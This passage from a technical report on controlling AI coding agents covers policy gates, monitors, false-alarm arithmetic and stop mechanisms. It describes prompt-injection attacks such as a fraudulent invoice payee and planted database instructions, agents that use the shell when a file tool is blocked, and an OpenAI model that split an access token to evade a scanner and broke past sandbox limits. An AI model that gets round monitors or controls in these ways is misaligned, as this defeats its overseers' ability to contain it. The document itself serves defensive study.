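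Nikolaou and colleagues get round this by checking the agent's plan before any of it runs. Their software translates the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker (a program that examines every path through such a machine) looks for paths on which the ticket stays open. If it finds one, the agent's model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the plan. The method requires a complete plan in advance, and it rejects some safe plans because the software approximates loops. A step in the plan can also still fail when the agent carries it out.

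Secrecy fails Schneider's conditions for another reason. Whether a message reveals the password depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different, so checking for a leak requires comparing runs. The two-state automaton avoids this comparison by forbidding far more than secrecy requires.

### A payment that looks right

In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) describes an agent whose task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000, a rule that allows one payment per task will stop the extra payment. An attacker could instead write an invoice that names Mallory as the payee. The agent would then pay the account given in the email, as it would with an honest invoice. Under Dongol's definition, this payment does not violate integrity, because an agent that ignored every injected instruction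 would make it too.

A rule about where data comes from doesn't separate the two cases either. If the gate refuses to pay any account number taken from an email, it blocks every honest invoice along with the fraud. A list of approved payees works better. Agenra's gate does the equivalent by accepting a recipient only if the address matches the result of a designated directory lookup. A list like this blocks the payment to Mallory, but a new supplier has to wait until someone adds its account. The list also doesn't protect against an inflated amount on a genuine supplier's invoice, or against a fraudster who persuades the person maintaining it to add an account.

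The case for a learned judge is strongest here. A capable model could compare the invoice with last year's and notice that the bank account has moved to another country, or that the bill covers work nobody ordered. No one could list all such signs in advance, and most of them are innocent on their own. The company's coding agent can cause similar trouble with a code change that subtly weakens a login check, or with a file of customer names labelled "test data". A hand-written gate will usually let both through.

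If the rules cover 60% of dangerous requests, then by the coverage formula from the previous section, halving the learned channel's failure rate halves the bound, from about 0.0004 to 0.0002. Proving the hand-written channel perfect would lower the bound far less.

However, the judge has to read the invoice, which Mallory wrote, so the judge's failure rate under attack may be close to 1. The company can limit the damage by letting the judge refuse actions that the rules allow but not approve actions that the rules forbid. Then, even if Mallory fools the judge completely, the company is no worse protected than with rules alone, and the main drawback is needless refusals. The argument from the invoice therefore supports adding a learned judge to a hand-written gate, but not removing the gate.

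### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the gate's protection earlier by restricting what untrusted text can influence. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023 that uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the task. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools.

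For example, a user might ask an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes a three-step program: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. An instruction planted in the channel can change the address that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a fourth step, because the channel's contents never reach the privileged model.

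Data could still be sent to the wrong address, so the interpreter attaches to every value a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs policies written as small Python functions, which take the call, its arguments and these records, and return allow or deny. One policy might block any call that would send text derived from a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read that file. In the company's case, such a policy would allow the message that the fix is live if nothing in the message derived from the password.

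According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under prompt injection, with task performance comparable to that of an agent without it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Separating plan from data therefore seems to reduce utility little, but enforcing the policies reduces it substantially, at least in banking. The invoice problem may be part of the reason, because banking tasks often involve paying an amount or an account that appears in a document.

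Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to leak through CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals the condition. The second leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which lies outside the tracked part of the system. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Both leaks illustrate Schneider's point about secrecy, since the difference between this run and another possible run gives the secret away.

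LLMbda tracks every value in a small programming language and comes with machine-checked proofs that the tracking is sound. It completed about as many of the same banking tasks as CaMeL running without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

CaMeL's guarantee also weakens when agents call other agents, as the company's agent does. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details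 to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents loses the guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted data. They repaired CaMeL by passing instructions and untrusted values between agents in separate channels. On their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repaired version. They ran these tests without any policies, so the results reflect only the effect of the separation. The repaired version completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

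A bigger obstacle for the company is that the privileged model has to write the program before anyone has read the data. This is fairly easy on AgentDojo, where *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans average 4.9 tool calls and that the planner can mostly list the possible cases in advance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the results depended mostly on the quality of the planner, and an early mistake tended to cause more. Debugging is probably closer to OSWorld, because the agent's next step depends on what the last test printed.

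### A verified core and the code around it

Agenra is closer to the company's situation because it lets the agent choose calls as it works. In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report, once. The policy marks the report as confidential, requires the message body to come from a tool that removes private fields, requires the recipient to match Alice's address in a particular directory, and allows only one send. For each call, a core checks these conditions against its own record of the task. The core is written in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. Sending the raw report fails the confidentiality check, and retrying a failed send fails the quota check.

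The proofs cover functions that the running core actually executes, which is not true of most verified designs. They don't cover the Python code that translates the policy, passes each call to the core, and then has to run exactly the call that the core approved. The tool that strips out private fields is also trusted without proof. If it misses one, its output is still labeled "Public", and the core lets it through. The core can check that a human reviewer approved a call, but not whether the reviewer was right to approve it.

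Policies can also omit a rule that nobody realised was needed. The basic version of the report policy required the body to come from the stripping tool but didn't restrict the tool's input. An attacker's text that passed through the tool would therefore qualify and use up the permission meant for the real report. One more rule closes this gap.

The separation between the agent and this core is weak. Agenra relies on object identity within a single Python process to keep the agent from altering its records, and Shivakumar and colleagues state that this method does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If an agent can run its own code in that process, the proofs lose much of their value. The company would have to put the gate in a separate process, under an account that the agent can't use.

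When a call needs human approval, Agenra ties the approval to that exact call. Dongol explains why this matters using the example of an agent that needs Alice's permission for each reply. If her approval covers the next use of the mail tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval to send private data, and the gate then refuses the reply she meant to approve. If her approval covers the exact text, the injected call goes through only when it would send that same reply. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data happened to equal Alice's reply.

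Shivakumar and colleagues pay unusual attention to what happens when people change the rules. Making a policy more permissive can block a legitimate task and allow a harmful one. Suppose a policy allows one deletion of file B and, further down the list, one deletion of file A. An agent can then delete A followed by B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, because the gate applies the first one that fits. The gate then refuses the deletion of B but would let the agent delete A a second time.

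Their software tries to prove that a revision preserves every task the old policy allowed. Of 51 revisions they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved those tasks and none of the other 30. Certification doesn't show that a revision is safe. Raising the send quota from one to two preserves every old task but also permits a second send, which the original policy was meant to prevent. A company that adds exceptions to its gate every week would need to run both this check and a separate safety check each time.

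### A kernel the agent cannot switch off

Dobrin and Chmiel concentrate on separation. They list four properties that a control needs if it is to bind an agent that doesn't cooperate:

- It runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
- It checks every consequential action beforehand, on the only path by which the action can take effect.
- It fails closed, to the point that the agent can't even start if the control is absent.
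- It leaves signed evidence that outsiders can verify, and that someone who takes over the control cannot forge.

Dobrin and Chmiel's implementation, the Unfireable Safety Kernel, is written in Rust. Requests pass through four checkpoints on the way to the kernel, any of which can reject them: at the web server, in the application, at the individual tool and in the client library. The software build fails if a checkpoint is missing. Dobrin and Chmiel contrast this with several commercial products in which the agent's own framework has to call the control, so actions taken by another path go unchecked.

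Dobrin and Chmiel correctly describe the fail-closed behaviour as machine-checked, but the verified function is tiny. It belongs to a circuit breaker, a component that temporarily stops sending requests when the kernel isn't responding. The function's inputs are the breaker's state, which has three possible values, and two yes-or-no facts about whether the waiting period is over and whether a trial request is already under way. The verification tool confirmed that the function refuses whenever it should across all twelve combinations. Dobrin and Chmiel also proved a related property of a simplified mathematical model of the gate.

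None of this specifies which actions the kernel will allow. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that evaluates policies and signs approvals, but did not prove it correct. Rules that have to change during operation live in a separate Python program, a "sidecar", which the kernel consults. The kernel limits who can change those rules and how, but if the set of patterns for a path is empty, everything on that path is allowed. They treat emptying the set as a privileged operation, but this is still a strange default in a design that otherwise blocks actions in uncertain cases.

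Dobrin and Chmiel also tested the kernel themselves, on a replica of their own production system. The kernel governed a deterministic world model, a program that simulates an environment and proposes changes to its own components, rather than a language-model agent. They wrote an adversary that tried to escape by rewriting the protected core. Out of 1,000 self-modifications, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's limit set to zero, it refused another 300, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorization round-trips, which included forged and replayed approvals, no attack succeeded.

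By the 3/n rule, 704 refusals without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, and 6,240 would put it below about 0.05%. Neither figure means much here, because the attempts were not independent random draws. A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same kind of request every time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many different kinds of attack were tried, and the gate's builders chose those. Dobrin and Chmiel call the results evidence about the attacks they tested, and have not yet commissioned outside attackers. They also assumed, without testing, that the adversary could neither read the operator's key nor alter the sidecar's environment.

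Before they switched from Python to Rust, the two versions gave identical output on all 1,000 test requests. The first full comparison after deployment still found nine differences that sampled tests had missed, and some of them affected decisions.

### Routes that miss the gate

Dobrin and Chmiel's requirement that the gate lie on the only path is probably the hardest to meet in a coding agent. Li and colleagues' study of agents as operating systems gives the broadest evidence for this. They searched documentation, source code and the research literature for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks. They judged 11 to be equivalent and 65 to be missing. In 26 cases the function existed, but its protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypassed. The other 14 worked in a substantially different way.

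Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as privilege levels, quotas and tamper-proof logs. Li and colleagues based 84 of the 116 verdicts on their own reading of the design. They tested 25 in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which confirmed 16, refined seven and changed two from missing to partly present.

Besides rules in the prompt, the study's audit by Anderson's criteria, mentioned earlier, covers training methods that teach a model to prioritize some instructions over others. Li and colleagues rate these as partly resistant to bypass, but neither tamper-proof nor verifiable. They rate designs like CaMeL as fully resistant to bypass and tampering, and partly verifiable. Hand-written rule languages and formal policy engines meet all three criteria, as sandboxes do.

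These marks apply only to the path that a defence covers. Li and colleagues' file-access experiment tested whether an agent could write outside its project folder. With permission prompts off, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked this, but under all three harnesses a shell command could write to the same place. In five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell every time, in four cases after the file tool had blocked it. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but they show that an agent may try another tool when one is blocked. Network access followed the same pattern, with checks in the tools that fetch web pages and none on the shell.

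The automaton for outside messages would fail in the same way if it watched only the mail tool, because an agent with a shell has many other ways to send data out. The company needs a check at a point that every route passes through. For outgoing data, that could be a sandbox whose only network connection leads to the gate. For cloud storage, it could be the provider's own access system. Both depend on the company setting up its machines and accounts correctly, which a proof about the gate's code can't show.

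## The monitor: deciding when to intervene

A gate that every route passes through can refuse any action that breaks a rule. An agent can still do harm with actions the rules allow, so someone or something has to decide when a run has gone wrong. After the security company CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for AI agents, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it" (Cybernews, *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

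Monitors range from a counter written in a few lines of code to a classifier attached to the agent's internal state. More integrated monitors can detect subtler problems, but their false alarms are harder to predict, and the company has more to redo when it replaces the agent's model.

### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor needs only a few running totals and the destination of each connection. It could halt the company's agent after 500 tool calls in an hour, after £50 of cloud spending in a day, or at the first connection to an address that isn't on a list. This monitor takes almost no computing power, and people can read all of its code. It belongs in a minimal core if it runs outside the agent.

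Coding agents have few such limits. Li and colleagues found none on file sizes, memory, open files, network traffic or the depth to which sub-agents can start further sub-agents. Token use has no budget either, although tokens cost money. Destination checks don't cover the shell. In tests with a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached an internal host in all five runs and Gemini CLI's agent did so in one of five.

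A limit doesn't stop harm that stays below it. One command can delete a database, and one short message to an approved address can contain a password. Limits work best against runaway loops and bulk copying, where the damage grows with the number of actions. They also cap the loss, so an agent with a working £50 limit can't run up a £5,000 bill, however badly its model behaves.

When the company replaces the model, the code that enforces the limit still works, but the numbers set in it may no longer be right. A new model that starts ten sub-agents at once could reach the hourly limit during normal work, and somebody will then be tempted to raise it.

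### A second model that reads actions

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is probably the best-documented learned reviewer. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it, but it reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which the agent could use to argue for approval, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it read the full transcript. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

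The classifier works in two stages. The first returns a single yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second reasons at length about the flagged calls only, and it reduced the false alarms to 0.4%. However, it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions after both stages could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

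In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted it. Judging permission is the reason to use a learned classifier. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

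Anthropic's best argument for its classifier is a comparison with people. In a study it published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In separate tests with Apollo Research, a safety company that wrote synthetic attacks for them, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.

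Another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, gives a rough idea of how many attacks a reviewer stops. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic also reports an average success rate of only 0.09% for its latest models without the extra safeguards, so almost no attacks would have succeeded without the classifier either. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in Codex, 19.0% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with an automatic reviewer. If the reviewer accounts for the whole difference, it stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

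Results look much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how far an action's effects could spread and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that overstepped and blocked 19.8% of those that didn't. Only 160 of the 253 actions went to the classifier, and it still missed 70.3% of the ones among them that overstepped. This is a second-hand account, and a model did much of the grading, with human verification, but the results suggest that a miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the test cases separate permitted actions from forbidden ones.

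The choice of reviewing model also matters. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such monitors, some weak models missed a lot but raised relatively few false alarms. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed less but raised moderately more false alarms.

A reviewer of this kind requires an extra model call for most consequential actions. It reads text, so it will run unchanged with a new agent model, but its test results may not hold for that model. The 52 overeager actions came from the models that Anthropic's staff happened to be using, and a new model may overstep in different ways. If the company uses one model as both agent and reviewer, the two may also share blind spots, which is a common-cause failure.

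### Reading the whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the strongest case for a monitor that reads more than one action at a time. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers, but a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared for the scanner to find. The sequence was plainly an attempt to get round a control, even though each step could pass as acceptable on its own.

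OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates.

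Some of those misses look more serious than their label. In one, the model connected to other machines under its owner's name and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. A monitor has to judge what the model attempts, even when the attempt fails, because a similar attempt could succeed.

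Reading sequences takes a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads the full history after every action reads about 500,000 actions over a run of 1,000. Checking less often uses less compute but gives the agent longer to act between checks. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, does for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this has a "significant compute cost", and treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. A sequence monitor also tends to act late, because a pattern takes several actions to show and the first of them may already have done damage.

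OpenAI's incidents also show that a monitoring scheme can become outdated when the model changes. Earlier models gave up when they met a sandbox restriction. The new one spent an hour finding a way through so that it could post a result on a public website, although it had been told to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so it wrote new ones based on the incidents. A company that upgrades its agent should probably expect to do the same.

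### The agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the token incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner, so a monitor reading this would not have had to infer the purpose from the commands. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Anthropic withholds the reasoning from its classifier but regards reading the reasoning and watching actions as complementary. A block rule may still catch an action when the model conceals its reasons for it, and written reasoning may reveal a bad purpose behind actions that look harmless.

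A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions has more text to process than one that reads only actions, and the company can't run it if its model provider withholds the reasoning. Agents can also evade learned monitors. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that a new process in Astra leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language, although several OpenAI researchers complained that earlier coverage had caused undue alarm. Replacing the agent's model can therefore remove some of the monitor's input, even if the monitor is unchanged.

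### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. The simplest probes multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. Because the model already computes the activations, a probe adds very little work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier.

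The probes were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the results concern users' prompts rather than agents' actions. Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution, but then any harmless token can trigger a false alarm, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected design averages scores over short windows of text and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Coding agents also accumulate long histories, so probes that monitor them will probably have the same problem.

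Probes and language models also work well together. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's output for the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise recommends probes as a first stage that takes little compute. Its probes reached an average AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) above 0.91.

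A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because an operator has to pick one threshold and accept its errors. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent that had just read an injected instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instruction. Two other monitors in the same test, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%. Gao considers the test too small to support a firm claim, since the plan called for at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed. On a larger benchmark for detecting high-stakes inputs, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 still missed 36% of them at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

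Changing the model disrupts probes more than the other four kinds. The new model's activations have a different meaning, so someone with access to its internals has to collect labelled examples and retrain the probe. This may take only a few positive examples, meaning examples of what the probe should detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied spam and honesty detection with only one to ten. Adding many negative examples generally helped more than keeping the two classes balanced, and adding synthetic positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Measuring the new probe's error rates takes far more data than training it.

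It is still unclear whether probes can find anything that no other monitor could. Gao points out that activations are determined by the model's input, so an observer with the full input and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as a probe. Probes have the advantage of making some of this information usable with little computation.

### Published error rates

| Monitor and test | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms |
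|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-stage classifier, overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% of real tool calls |
| Same classifier, synthetic data theft | 5.7% | 0.4% of real tool calls |
| Anthropic's later classifier, Apollo Research's attacks | 7% | not published |
| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks, as reported by BestHub | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on short cyberattack prompts (Kramár and colleagues) | 8.6% | 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts |
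| Selected probe on the same prompts | 8.6% | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts |
| Selected probe, attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 11.5% of harmless security conversations |
| Gao's probe on an injected agent | 100% | threshold set for 5% |
| OpenAI's sequence monitor | not published | not published |

These figures show that the false-alarm rate can rise more than tenfold when the harmless cases resemble the harmful ones. They can't be used to rank the monitors, because each test used different cases and a different definition of harm.

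### A monitor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of learned monitor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that a monitor trained to imitate people, or to earn rewards, might acquire goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would only estimate probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would keep no memory between questions.

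As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would identify the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them. The system would reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. For example, a rule against deleting customer data might or might not cover archived records, so the guardrail would consider both readings. It would also reject questions with nearly impossible premises, because probabilities that depend on them are poorly defined and an agent might exploit that.

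The safety argument is that each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer to serve a purpose. But a trained network would only approximate that probability. The argument also doesn't apply to the short-term version of the plan, which is an existing language model with extra training. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to guarantee protection against an agent that hides its goals. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily circumvent it.

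*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues against that requirement. Its theorems imply that a filter weaker than the system it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. If the guardrail is just as capable, the paper sees little reason to run the untrusted agent, since the two probably cost about the same. One answer is that a system that only estimates probabilities doesn't do the agent's work, and making it do that work would bring back some of the danger. The objection about cost is harder to answer. The theorems matter less for a monitor backed by hand-written limits, since it can be useful without blocking everything.

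### A thousand false alarms for ten true ones

Suppose a large operator's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be better than most of the published results. On an average day,

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 99 alarms in every 100 are false, even though the monitor flags only one harmless action in a thousand. Better detection would hardly help, since even perfect detection would add only one true alarm every ten days. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Showing that a monitor meets that rate takes about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, by the 3/n rule. At the error rates Anthropic published for overeager actions, the same million actions would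 produce about 4,000 false alarms and eight true ones.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. If a harmless task gives a monitor n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p and all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Gao's example, a 5% rate over ten chances gives 40%. At the 0.1% rate above, a session of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm, and a session of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere between p and np, where p is the rate per action and n is the number of actions, so an operator has to measure the rate on whole tasks.

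That takes many tasks. Gao's method follows the exact version of the 3/n rule, so it needs 59 independent harmless tasks before it can set any threshold for a 5% rate, and almost 3,000 for a 0.1% rate. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few even for a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Pausing or stopping

If every alarm in the example ended a session for good, the operator would lose about a thousand harmless pieces of work a day to catch ten harmful actions. This is worthwhile only if the average harmful action does more than about 100 times as much damage as a needless stop. If a lost session wastes £20 of work, the average harmful action has to do more than roughly £2,000 of damage. A leaked customer database easily exceeds that, but most overeager deletions probably cause less damage.

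A pause changes the calculation because the work can continue afterwards. Suppose a reviewer clears each alarm in two minutes, at a cost of £1. With 99 false alarms for each true one, a pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent exceeds about £100. The operator would still need about 34 hours of reviewing a day, and the calculation assumes that reviewers will recognise the true alarms among so many false ones. For actions that rarely occur in honest work, such as an attempt to switch off the log, a fixed rule can stop the agent automatically without causing so many false alarms.

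OpenAI and Anthropic both avoid ending a session at the first alarm. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session. Its first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has been tuning it to interrupt less. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a block and tries something else, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If there are too many blocks and no person to ask, the harness ends the process. The limit of twenty blocks per session is better suited to an afternoon of work than to a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 5,000 harmless calls will be blocked twenty times on average, and the harness will then stop it although it did nothing wrong.

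Retries also carry a risk, because an agent looking for a safer way to do its task may find an unsafe route that the monitor doesn't cover. OpenAI's account suggests that newer models search for longer.

With the well-calibrated probability of harm that Bengio and colleagues want, an operator could let the agent continue when the probability is one in 100,000, pause it at one in a hundred and stop it at one in two, choosing these thresholds based on the consequences of each action. Current monitors produce scores rather than calibrated probabilities, and Gao's results show that a threshold chosen on one set of cases can work poorly on another.

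### When the reviewer breaks

A learned monitor usually runs as a remote service, so it will sometimes fail to answer. Li and colleagues tested how the reviewers built into Claude Code and Codex CLI handle this. They simulated five failures: a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. Both reviewers failed closed, blocking the action in all five cases, though only after one to three minutes of retries. The drawback is that an outage at the model provider halts the agents' work.

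Li and colleagues also tested the reviewers in Codex CLI and Claude Code on harmless actions, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol as the reviewing model in both. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and refused the other, an action on a harmless test file, as "irreversible local destruction", with a message that the agent might try another tool. These samples are far too small to show whether false alarms are rare enough to avoid the base-rate problem. Thirty approvals out of 30 are compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%, a hundred times the rate in the example.

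Failing closed protects against an absent reviewer but not against a wrong verdict. Both reviewers read the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification, which Anthropic strips out. Its verdict goes into a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues did not try to trick either reviewer into approving something harmful, so their experiment does not measure how often that would work.

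### A monitor that can request a stop but not block one

Learned monitors are useful but unreliable, which suggests giving them a limited role. A short, hand-written stop controller could act on a single request from the operator, the fixed limits or the learned monitor. The monitor could request a pause or a stop, but it could not cancel, delay or outvote a request from another source. The same reasoning applied at the gate, where a learned judge could refuse actions but not approve forbidden ones.

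If an attacker tricks the monitor into not requesting a stop, the operator and the limits still work as they would without it. A dangerous run continues only if every source fails to request a stop, so adding the monitor can't make a missed danger more likely, unless people loosen the limits because they trust it. The monitor does make needless stops more likely, so its requests should normally lead to a pause.

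Ordinary design decisions can break this rule by accident. If the operator's stop button is part of the monitor's dashboard, a crash of the monitor blocks the operator. If the monitor can clear a pause, it can undo a stop that someone else ordered, so the authority to resume has to belong to someone else, such as the user in OpenAI's system. If a daily cap on pauses is used to limit false alarms, an attacker could use up the allowance with harmless but unusual actions and then act freely.

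In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second stage can clear a call that the first stage flagged. This lets one learned component overrule another, which is acceptable because it removes most of the false alarms. But the second stage should not be able to clear an alarm from a spending limit. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built is slightly stricter, because it treats a very high probe score as an attack without a second check.

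The controller also needs to detect when the monitor has stopped working. The monitor could send a signal every few seconds, and the controller could pause the agent if a signal fails to arrive. Otherwise, a monitor that runs alongside the agent could be down for minutes while the agent carries on. The signals and requests should travel over a channel that the agent can't write to, unlike the verdict file in Codex CLI.

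None of this makes the monitor more accurate. If no fixed limit describes a harm and no person is watching for it, as may happen with a code change that quietly weakens a login check, the learned monitor may be the only possible source of a stop request. In that case, the whole system's miss rate for that harm is the same as the monitor's.

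## The stop path: what must be cut for an agent to halt

When the stop controller accepts a request to halt the company's agent, it has to end the agent's work on the developer's machine, on the model provider's servers and in the cloud account. Ending it in only one place can leave the rest running.

Even one agent on one computer can be hard to stop. The America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, recounts how an agent belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, began deleting her entire inbox and kept going despite many attempts to stop it. Yue said she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down.

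### Following one stop order

The controller first checks who sent the order. A stop order can carry a digital signature, which a few lines of standard code can verify. Without this check, anyone who can reach the controller can halt the company's work. Accepting a forged order to resume is usually worse than accepting a forged order to stop, so the controller can be fairly lenient about stop orders and strict about resuming. The order should go to the controller rather than into the agent's prompt, where the agent could ignore it.

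Next, the controller ends inference, the computation by which the model produces its replies. It closes the harness's connection to the model provider and cancels the key that authorises model calls. Without this step, the loop keeps producing new actions. If the controller closes the connection but leaves the key valid, a script with a copy of the key can open another connection. Ending inference doesn't stop running programs that don't need the model, such as a script the agent wrote earlier to copy files.

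The controller then kills the harness and every program it has started. On Linux, ending a program doesn't automatically end its children. An orphaned program keeps running under a new parent, usually init, the first process the system starts. A controller that searches from parent to child can therefore miss any program whose parent has already exited. Starting the agent in a Linux control group and killing the whole group is more reliable, because each new process is placed in its parent's group. A process with administrator rights could move itself out of the group, so the agent shouldn't have those rights.

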